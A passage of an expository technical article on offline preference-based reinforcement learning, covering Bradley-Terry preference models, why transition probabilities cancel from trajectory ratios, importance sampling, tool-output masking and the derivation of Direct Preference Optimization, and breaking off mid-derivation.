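# Learning a policy from logged trajectory preferences when the environment's dynamics are unknown

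## Trajectories, preferences and logged data

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program acts, its surroundings change, and it acts again, collecting a numerical reward along the way. It normally improves by trial and error. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn how to act from recordings of earlier runs and, for some pairs of recordings, a person's judgement of which run was better. It cannot try out actions while learning, and it is not given the reward.

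Intensive care is a good example of why someone would learn a policy from logged data and preferences. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong treatment decision can kill, so a half-trained program cannot experiment on patients, and that it is hard to put a number on the worth of a single decision. But treatment histories exist, and a clinician can say which of two went better.

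### A robot that may slip

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model for this kind of problem. It has states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking that action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Every run here ends after a fixed number of steps $H$, called the horizon.

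For example, suppose a robot has to bring a parcel from a doorway to a hall, with $H = 2$. At the doorway it can go the short way, across a wet floor, or the long way round. On the short way it reaches the hall with probability 0.8 and slips and falls with probability 0.2. The long way always gets it to the hall but gives a reward of −1 because it uses up battery. At the second step the robot has only one available action in each state. In the hall it hands over the parcel and receives a reward of 10, and on the floor it calls for help and receives 0.

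A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ is the record of one run, and a segment is part of a trajectory. The return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The robot has only three possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Return | Probability if the robot tosses a fair coin at the doorway |
|---|---|---|
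| Short way, no slip | 10 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Short way, slip | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Long way | 9 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The last column follows a general formula. For a fixed starting state, the probability of a trajectory under a policy is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\;\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

The first product comes from the policy. The second comes from the environment and is the same for every policy, so it cancels in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies.

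The return describes what happened. To judge a policy one needs what happens on average, and for that there are two value functions:

$$V^\pi_h(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_h=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\Big].$$

$V$ is the expected future reward from a state, and $Q$ is the expected future reward when the next action is also given. At the doorway, the short way has $Q = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and the long way has $Q = -1 + 10 = 9$. The coin-tossing robot therefore has $V = 8.5$ there, and a robot that follows the optimal policy and always takes the long way has $V = 9$.

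The advantage $A = Q - V$ compares an action with the policy's average. The optimal advantage $A^*$, which takes both $Q$ and $V$ from the optimal policy, will be the most useful later. It is 0 for a best action and negative for anything worse, so here it is 0 for the long way and −1 for the short way. The run with the highest return in the table, 10, began with the short way, so it made the worse decision and was lucky.

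Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, define the occupancy measure $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ as the probability that a run of $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. It sums the probabilities of all the paths that lead there. For example, the coin-tossing robot hands over a parcel in the hall with probability 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and this total does not show which way the robot came.

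The same framework fits a language model that calls tools. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats solving a maths problem as a decision process in which each action is a piece of reasoning plus some code, and the environment returns the code's output. The state is the entire history so far (the problem and all earlier actions and outputs), so the Markov property holds by construction. The reward may come only at the end, such as 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

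*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) goes further by letting the reward be any function of the whole trajectory, even one that isn't a sum of per-step rewards. The best policy may then depend on what happened earlier in the run as well as on the current state.

### The offline condition

In offline learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the learner gets a data set it cannot add to, and its policy is used in the environment only after training ends. This is stricter than off-policy learning, in which a program learns from data that other policies gathered but usually keeps gathering more. The learner has no simulator either. In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) ask a person to compare replays of segments the robot has already executed,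 so they need neither new physical runs nor an accurate simulation.

The learner cannot interact with the environment, but it may still be allowed to query the judge. Shin et al. and Pace et al. both let the learner choose which pairs of trajectories to ask about. In the simplest version of the problem, the judgements and the trajectories are both fixed in advance.

The behaviour policy $\mu$ is the rule for acting used by whoever or whatever produced the recordings. It is often unknown, and *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats it as unknown from the outset. There may also be more than one policy. Shin and colleagues allow for data from random behaviour, several policies or several human demonstrators, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds logs of production controllers and human decisions of mixed quality. If one operator always sent the robot across the wet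 floor, another always sent it round, and they worked equal shifts, their pooled log would look just like the coin-tosser's.

Information about which behaviour is good matters most when the log contains a fair amount of bad or irrelevant behaviour. Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in standard offline benchmarks with zero or a single constant. When the log held only expert behaviour, the learning algorithms still often reached expert performance. Shin and colleagues attribute this to many of these algorithms coming close to copying the logged actions. Performance dropped significantly when the data were random or came from many different tasks. Good results on expert-only data are therefore weak evidence that a method can learn from preferences.

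An offline learner does not know what would have followed from an action that nobody took, and it cannot find out by trying. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives this as the reason offline learning is the harder case. Yet a policy that improves on $\mu$ must at some point act differently from $\mu$. If the log contains no run by the long way, the learner has no data showing that the carpet there is dry. Levine and colleagues concede that good behaviour may be impossible to discover when it is missing from the data, and from there on they assume that the data cover it.

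### From judgements to probabilities

Each preference data point consists of two trajectories and a label showing which one the judge preferred. In Ren and Xie's set-up, both trajectories come from the same $\mu$, while Zhan and colleagues allow them to come from different sources. For a language model, the two trajectories normally start from the same state, since the judge compares two attempts at the same prompt.

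To learn from the labels one needs an assumption about how they come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With the return as the score,

$$\Pr(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2)=\sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

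The logistic function $\sigma$ gives 0.5 for equal scores, $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ for a difference of 1, and 0.9999 for a difference of 9. A judge who goes by returns therefore prefers the robot's lucky run across the wet floor (10) to the long way round (9) about 73% of the time. The same judge prefers the long way to the run that ended in a fall almost every time.

The formula depends only on differences between returns. Adding 100 to every return leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of labels can determine the absolute level of the returns. Ren and Xie note that this is harmless because the same shift also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

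The scale of the returns does affect the preference probabilities. Ren and Xie multiply the returns by a constant $\gamma$ before comparing them. If two returns differ by 1, the probability of preferring the trajectory with the higher return is 0.73 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.88 with $\gamma = 2$. As $\gamma$ grows, the judge contradicts the returns less often, and when $\gamma$ is close to 0 the judge is nearly guessing.

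The model also does not specify what the score is. It is commonly the return, but Xiong and colleagues assume only that some utility of the whole trajectory exists, and other researchers use the optimal advantage. The logistic curve is also a convenience, since Zhan and colleagues state their preference model for any increasing function of the score difference.

### The reference policy

A learner could now look for the policy with the highest expected return and stop there. Most work in this area adds a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and maximises

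$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[R(\tau)-\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$. It is zero when the two policies give every action in a state the same probability, grows as they differ more, and is infinite if $\pi$ takes an action that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ never takes. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Suppose the robot's reference policy is the coin-tosser. The best policy under this objective then goes the long way about 52% of the time when $\beta = 10$, hardly more often than the coin-tosser, and over 99% of the time when $\beta = 0.2$.

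Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalising departures from the reference policy, both from the training of language models. First, a reward estimated from data is accurate only near that data, and without a penalty the optimiser will move to wherever the estimate is too high. Second, the penalty keeps the output varied, whereas an unpenalised policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Xiong and colleagues describe the choice of $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, as a trade-off. A stronger penalty guards against overfitting and forgetting other tasks, while a weaker one lets the model move further from the reference policy and do better on the current task.

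The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ may or may not be the same as $\mu$. The learner chooses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and can compute its probabilities, whereas $\mu$ is whatever policy generated the log. Rafailov and colleagues use the model that generated the data as the reference when it is available. Otherwise, they train a substitute on the preferred answers to narrow the gap between $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\mu$. Any remaining gap weakens their first reason for staying close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because doing so then does not guarantee staying close to the data.

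### Three things the learner does not know

Papers in this field speak of an "unknown environment", or of learning "without a model", and can mean quite different kinds of ignorance.

The reward is unknown because the log does not record it, and only the preference labels provide information about it. For example, knowing that the robot slipped on two of its ten trips across the wet floor does not help decide whether delivering a parcel is worth draining the battery.

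The transition dynamics are unknown because nobody has written down how the environment responds. They can be estimated from the logged transitions, whether or not anyone has judged the trajectories, but the preference labels don't directly help. For example, two slips in ten trips give an estimated slip probability of about 0.2. Unknown dynamics can also be deterministic. A code interpreter may return the same output for the same code every time, but a learner that has no model of the interpreter still cannot predict the output.

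The behaviour policy can be estimated from how often each action follows each state in the log. Knowing this policy exactly would not answer either of the other two questions. Some methods need its action probabilities to reweight the data, and others don't use them.

Pace and colleagues fit a transition model to the logged transitions and a reward to the preferences, then bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is a sum of two terms. One shrinks as the number of logged transitions grows and the other as the number of preference labels grows, so collecting more labels does not reduce the term that comes from not knowing the dynamics.

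Methods differ mainly in which of these unknowns they estimate and which they try to avoid.

- **Fitting the policy directly.** Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that a policy comes straight out of the preference labels, and Xiong and colleagues extend this from single answers to trajectories of many steps.
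- **Reading preferences as judgements of decisions.** *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) starts from the proposal in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people compare how far each run departed from optimal decisions, which would make the robot's long way the favourite even over the lucky short one, and it then expresses the optimal advantage through the policy's own log-probabilities.
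- **Learning the reward first.** Zhan and colleagues estimate the reward from the labels and, where the dynamics are unknown, the transition probabilities from the log, and then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable estimates that still fit the data.

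## Why the transition probabilities cancel, and what that assumes

The trajectory ratio is a trajectory's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The transition probabilities cancel from it, so a learner can compute it without knowing how the environment works. If the starting state can vary, both probabilities also contain the probability $\rho(s_1)$ of starting in $s_1$, which cancels too:

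$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau)}
&=\frac{\rho(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}{\rho(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}\\[4pt]
&=\frac{\rho(s_1)}{\rho(s_1)}\;\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}\;\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}\frac{P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}{P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)}\\[4pt]
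&=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line regroups the factors. Each fraction containing $P$ then has the same numerator and denominator, because we score both policies on the same recorded transition. The denominator is not zero, since the transition happened.

For example, a trajectory might have two actions with one transition between them. The policy $\pi$ gives the two actions probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives them 0.5 and 0.25. The calculation below covers a rare transition and a common one, and it leaves out the starting state, which also cancels.

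| Transition probability | Under $\pi$ | Under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0125 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125 | 3.2 |

The trajectory is nine times as probable in the second row as in the first, but in both rows it is 3.2 times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The action probabilities alone give the same ratio, since (0.8/0.5) × (0.5/0.25) = 3.2.

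Preference methods mostly use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over steps. The log-ratio score of a trajectory is

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau)}=\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the trajectory above scores $0.1 \times \log 3.2 \approx 0.12$. A preference loss subtracts one trajectory's score from another's. Xiong and colleagues show that the transition probabilities cancel within each score, before the subtraction, so the two trajectories need not share any transitions.

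### The same identity in off-policy evaluation

The identity is much older than preference learning for language models. It comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from runs of another. The usual method is importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded return by the trajectory ratio between the target policy and the behaviour policy, then averages the results. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, write this ratio as a product of action-probability ratios, with no transition probabilities.

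The average comes out right because the behaviour policy's trajectory probability cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big]=\sum_\tau p_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)].$$

Suppose the coin-tossing robot produced the log, and we want the value of always going the short way. Short runs, whether clean or with a slip, get the weight 1/0.5 = 2, and long runs get 0. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 9 = 8, which is the true value of the short way. The weights don't include the slip probability because the log already reflects it: clean short runs are four times as common there as slips.

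Shelton (2001), in *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling*, shows that the cancellation still holds in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the learner sees only an observation $x$ that depends on a hidden state $s$. He splits the probability of a history into two factors. The first contains the starting, observation and transition probabilities, and the learner cannot compute it because it depends on the hidden states. The second is the product of the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid x)$, which the learner can compute. The first factor doesn't depend on the policy, so it cancels from the ratio whatever the hidden states were, and the learner doesn't have to infer them.

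Shelton did not claim the idea as new and cites earlier statements of it. Peshkin and Shelton's *Learning from Scarce Experience* (2002) bases a family of policy-search algorithms on it. The trajectory ratio lets a search reuse all its old runs when the candidate policy changes, whereas a search that estimates each candidate only from that policy's own runs has to discard them. The policies in these algorithms may depend on the entire preceding history of observations and actions. McGill University's lecture slides *Off-Policy Learning* (2022) reproduce the derivation from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

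### What has to be true

The transition probabilities cancel only if both policies act in the same environment. This holds by definition when two policies are compared on paper, but the environment where the robot will work may differ from the one where the log was recorded. Suppose the log dates from winter, when the robot slips 20% of the time, and in summer it slips 5% of the time. The weighted average still gives 8 for the short way, which is correct for winter, but the summer value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Correcting the ratio would require an extra factor for each transition, and computing that factor requires knowing the transition probabilities in both seasons.

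The starting states must also come from the same distribution for the log and the new policy. Precup and colleagues assume that every episode begins with a draw from one fixed distribution. If the logged episodes mostly begin at the doorway and the new policy's episodes will mostly begin at the loading bay, $\rho(s_1)$ no longer cancels. Comparing two attempts at the same prompt, as is usual for language models, avoids this problem.

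The cancellation also assumes that the environment does not adapt to the policy. In the formula, $P$ depends on the state and the action, not on which policy chose the action. Suppose the cleaners notice that a robot mostly takes the long way and stop drying the short one, so the robot's probability of slipping there rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If that robot goes the short way 10% of the time, the action probabilities give a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 against the coin-tosser for a run that ends in a slip. The true ratio is 0.2 × (0.4/0.2) = 0.4. The environment can still respond to actions within a run, as long as the state includes what it responds to. For example, $P$ can account for a user who answers a chatbot's last message, but not for one who answers differently after learning which model is on the other end.

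The action probabilities must depend only on logged information. This condition matters most when the denominator is $\mu$. Suppose a human operator looked at the floor before choosing a route, but the log does not record whether it was wet. Then the logged state does not determine the operator's action probabilities, and the weights can be wrong (this is confounding). The learner chooses $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and can restrict both to logged information, so the log-ratio score is at least computable whatever the operator saw.

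A policy with a private memory is a milder case. For example, a controller might toss a coin once at the start, then always go left after heads and always go right after tails. It goes left at any given step with probability 0.5, but two lefts in a row also have probability 0.5, not the 0.25 given by multiplying the per-step probabilities. *Importance Sampling Estimate for Policies with Memory* (Shelton, 2001) shows how to compute the ratio efficiently in such cases. The world's factor still cancels, and the agent's factor becomes a sum over all the memory sequences that could have produced the recorded actions. The learner can compute this sum because the way its own policy's memory works is known.

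Finally, the denominator must not be zero where the numerator is positive. For the log-ratio score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ must give some probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, and for importance sampling $\mu$ must do the same. Sources differ in how strict they make this condition. The McGill slides require only that $\mu$ sometimes takes every action that the target policy takes. Precup and colleagues require $\mu$ to give every action in every state a positive probability. Peshkin and Shelton require all action probabilities to stay above some fixed minimum, and they use that minimum to bound how many runs an accurate estimate needs.

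A violation of the support condition may produce no error message. Suppose the log contains only short runs and the target policy always goes the long way. Every weight is then 0, so the estimated value is also 0, although the true value is 9. The average weight is a partial check, since it should be 1 when the condition holds. Here it is 0, which shows that some of the target policy's behaviour is missing from the log.

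Pooled logs can satisfy the condition even when no single contributor does. For example, suppose the short-way and long-way operators worked equal shifts and their logs are pooled. One way to estimate the value of the long way would be to divide each run's probability by its probability under the operator who supervised it. Short runs would get weight 0 and long runs weight 1, giving an average return of 4.5, half the true value. Shelton instead divides by the average of the run's probabilities under all the behaviour policies. A long run then has the denominator (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and the weight 2, so the estimate is 9. The transition probabilities contribute the same factor to every term in the denominator, so they still cancel.

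All of this assumes that the denominator, the behaviour policy's probability of each logged action, is known. Precup and colleagues say that their importance-sampling methods need these probabilities explicitly, and that for complex agents they may not exist. Their alternative, tree backup, weights by the target policy's probabilities alone and uses value estimates for the actions not taken. It can therefore work with a completely unknown behaviour policy, as long as that policy never stops visiting any state-action pair.

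Another option is to estimate $\mu$ from the log. Hanna, Niekum and Stone, in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, find that this reduces sampling error even when the true probabilities are available. Suppose the coin-tosser goes the short way in 45 of 100 runs and gets through cleanly on 36 of those 45. With the true probability of 0.5, the estimate for the short way is 36 × 10 / (0.5 × 100) = 7.2. With the observed frequency of 0.45, it is 36 × 10 / (0.45 × 100) = 8, which corrects for the log having 45 short runs instead of the expected 50.

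### Ratios that still contain the dynamics

The transition probabilities cancel when we take the ratio of one trajectory's probabilities under two policies, but generally not when we take the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities under one policy. For example, the coin-tosser makes a clean short run with probability 0.4 and slips with probability 0.1, so the clean run is four times as likely. The robot's actions have the same probabilities in both runs, so the factor of four comes entirely from the floor's transition probabilities (0.8/0.2), which can't be worked out from the policy.

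The occupancy ratio also depends on the dynamics, even though it compares two policies, because it is a ratio of sums over paths and a factor that differs from path to path does not cancel from it. Suppose $\pi$ goes the long way 90% of the time. It hands over a parcel in the hall with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.98, against 0.9 for the coin-tosser, so the occupancy ratio is about 1.09. If the slip probability were 0.5 instead of 0.2, these probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.75, and the ratio would be about 1.27. The trajectory ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the long way and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the short way, whatever the slip probability.

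*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that, in general, the occupancy ratio is the conditional expectation of the trajectory ratio given the state and action. In the example, four ninths of the coin-tosser's arrivals in the hall come by the short way and five ninths by the long way, so the occupancy ratio there is 4/9 × 0.2 + 5/9 × 1.8 ≈ 1.09. These fractions depend on the slip probability, so a learner can't compute them from the action probabilities alone, but it can estimate them by counting arrivals in the log.

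### When the state contains the whole history

There is an important exception. If the state includes everything that has happened so far, only one path leads to it. A robot in the hall that came by the short way is then in a different state from a robot in the hall that came by the long way. The sum over paths has a single term, and the occupancy ratio at step $h$ becomes

$$\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}_h(s_h,a_h)}=\prod_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

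For the robot that came the long way this is 1.8 at any slip probability.

Language agents fit this exception because their state is the entire history. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) rely on it in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. Their objective penalises $\pi$ for visiting state-action pairs with different frequencies from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, whereas the objective in the previous section penalised differences in action probabilities. The resulting preference loss contains occupancy ratios. The transition function cancels from these ratios because it is the same for both policies, as they remark, and because they write the occupancy measure as the probability of a single path, which their definition of the state makes legitimate. The first reason alone is not enough, as the robot in the hall shows.

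An early action appears in the occupancy ratio of its own step and of every later one, so it ends up counting for more in their loss. With a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps matter less, the log-ratio at step $t$ of a trajectory of $T$ steps (counting from $t = 0$) gets the weight

$$\frac{\delta^t\,(1-\delta^{T-t})}{1-\delta^T}.$$

With three steps and $\delta = 0.5$ the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14.

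Even when the ratio can be computed, policies may be unable to reach the optimum that the loss assumes. Shi and colleagues' derivation starts from an ideal occupancy measure, which multiplies each state-action pair's frequency under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by a factor that grows with the pair's reward. For the robot, this would make clean short runs more common relative to slips, which no policy can do because the floor alone fixes the proportion at four to one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the transition function can make this ideal unattainable, and they call their loss a good approximation in general.

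### Text that the environment wrote

With language agents, it is easy to lose the cancellation by accident. The record of a run is one long text in which the model's reasoning and code alternate with tool output. A language model can assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that text, including tokens the model didn't write, so one can easily run the entire record through $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and divide the results. Xiong and colleagues describe earlier work that does this, treating everything after the prompt as a single action by the model.

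The resulting ratio has an extra factor for every piece of tool output $o$:

$$\frac{\pi(o\mid s,a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid s,a)}.$$

Both numbers are models' estimates of the environment's probability of producing $o$, and they differ as soon as training has changed $\pi$. Suppose the interpreter printed −3, and $\pi$ gave that output a probability of 0.6 while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave it 0.3. The trajectory ratio of 3.2 in the first example would become 6.4, even though the model's own choices haven't changed. Training on such ratios also gives the model credit for predicting the interpreter's output in preferred runs, even though the model doesn't choose that output.

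This problem remains even when the tool is deterministic. The interpreter may be certain to print −3, but the two models can still assign that output probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

The remedy is to mask the tool output, which means leaving its tokens out of the sum of log-probabilities. Xiong and colleagues' code does this with one change, labelling every token from outside the model −100 so that the loss skips it. The model still reads the output, so later actions can depend on it. In the notation above, $o$ remains part of the state $s$ but no longer counts as part of the action $a$.

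Xiong and colleagues compared the masked loss with an unmasked version on two standard sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH. Starting from the same model, a version of Google's Gemma with 7 billion parameters, they got these percentages of correct answers:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Unmasked loss | 81.7 | 48.9 |
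| Masked loss, reference model updated each round | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Masked loss, reference model fixed | 79.9 | 48.0 |

The second and third rows show a gain of a little over 2 points on each set with masking. But the masked loss with a fixed reference model did worse than the unmasked loss, so the choice of reference mattered more than masking. The models also generated new solutions between rounds of training, which an offline learner cannot do. These results therefore support masking only modestly, and the case for it rests mainly on the algebra.

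### A weight and a score

The trajectory ratio can be used as a weight that multiplies the logged outcome, or its logarithm can be used as a score that replaces the outcome. Random transitions are harmless in the first use but can cause errors in the second.

The weighted average is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many possible logs, and nothing in the proof requires deterministic transitions. Precup and colleagues prove the same for a refined version in which each reward gets only the action ratios up to the point where it arrives. The later ratios can go because, given the past, each of them averages 1:

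$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=1.$$

Unbiased estimates can still be far off in any one log, especially when trajectories are long, so many researchers divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, accepting some bias to reduce variance. According to Shelton, when all $n$ runs come from one policy, this multiplies the expected difference between the estimates for two candidate policies by $(n-1)/n$. With ten runs, the estimated difference averages 90% of its true size, and the better policy still has the higher expected estimate.

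A preference log contains no returns, so a learner who wants to weight returns must first estimate the reward from the labels. The log-ratio score is attractive because it skips this step, but each score belongs to a single trajectory, so there is no average over runs in which good luck in one could offset bad luck in another.

The robot's two short runs contain the same choice at the doorway and no other real choice, so they have the same log-ratio score for every $\pi$. A Bradley-Terry model built on that score has to give each run a 50% chance of being preferred, and changing $\pi$ cannot alter this. But the runs' returns are 10 and 0, so a judge who goes by returns will pick the clean run more than 99.9% of the time. Xiong and colleagues therefore say their loss is valid only when transitions are deterministic, which they take to be true of most uses of a code interpreter in maths. The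 equal scores would be right for a judge who compares decisions rather than returns, since the robot made the same decision in both runs.

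## Fitting the policy directly to trajectory preferences

A learner can replace the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-ratio score. Learning from preferences then becomes a supervised problem of fitting the policy so that its scores predict the judge's choices. This requires the logged actions, the labels, and the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, but no reward model, dynamics model or simulator.

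*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the usual alternative, which is much more work. A developer first fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then runs reinforcement learning against that model, with the policy generating fresh samples throughout. The second stage takes a lot of computing power and has several settings that are hard to get right. It is also a problem for an offline learner with many-step trajectories, because fresh samples require an environment that responds to the policy's actions, and the learner has only the log.

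Under certain assumptions, fitting the policy directly gives the same policy as learning a reward model first and then optimizing against it. This equivalence is the best argument for the direct method. Rafailov and colleagues showed it for a single decision when they introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

### One decision

Suppose a language model has already run working code for a maths problem and only has to state the answer. A right answer has reward 1 and a wrong answer has reward 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$.

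For a single state, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

To find its maximum, define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

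The normalising constant $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s),$$

and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In the example, $Z = 0.5e^{2}+0.5\approx 4.19$, and the optimal policy gives the right answer with probability $0.5e^2/4.19\approx 0.88$.

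DPO is possible because the reward can be written as the log-ratio score of the optimal policy plus $\beta\log Z(s)$. Computing $Z(s)$ for text is infeasible because it would mean summing over every possible answer. But $Z(s)$ depends only on the state, and the judge compares two answers from the same state, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. In the example, the right answer scores $0.5\log(0.88/0.5)\approx 0.28$ and the wrong one $0.5\log(0.12/0.5)\approx -0.72$, so the scores differ by 1, as the rewards do.

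Writing $a^+$ for the preferred answer and $a^-$ for the other, the Bradley-Terry model then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\Big).$$

Training usually starts from $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where every score is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Each update then pushes the log-probability of $a^+$ up and that of $a^-$ down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\text{losing score}-\text{winning score})$. This factor is 0.95 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by a margin of 3 and 0.05 for one that it ranks correctly by the same margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

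### Many decisions

Now the model also writes the code. It chooses between a program that works and one that crashes, each again with reference probability 0.5. After a crash, the model's answer is always wrong. The reward still comes only at the end.

Xiong and colleagues solve the many-step problem backwards from the last step. At each step they use the one-decision solution, with the action's total future worth in place of its reward:

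$$Q_h(s_h,a_h)=r(s_h,a_h)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big],\qquad V_h(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_h(s,a)/\beta},$$

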